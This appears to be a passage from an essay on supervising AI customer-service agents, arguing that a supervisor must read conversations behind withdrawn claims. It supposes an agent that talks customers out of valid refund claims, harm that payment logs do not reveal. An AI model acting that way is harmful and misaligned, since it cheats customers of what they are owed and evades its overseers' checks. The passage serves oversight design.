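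Neither remedy works when the agent does harm without taking any action that looks suspicious. If the agent persuades customers to drop valid claims, the payment log shows only that it made no refund. The same paper argues that people should be able to contest what an agent has done, and the retailer could offer every customer a human review, as Utah does for patients. But a customer who believes what the agent said has no reason to ask for one. The supervisor therefore has to include some withdrawn claims in her sample and read the conversations that led to them.
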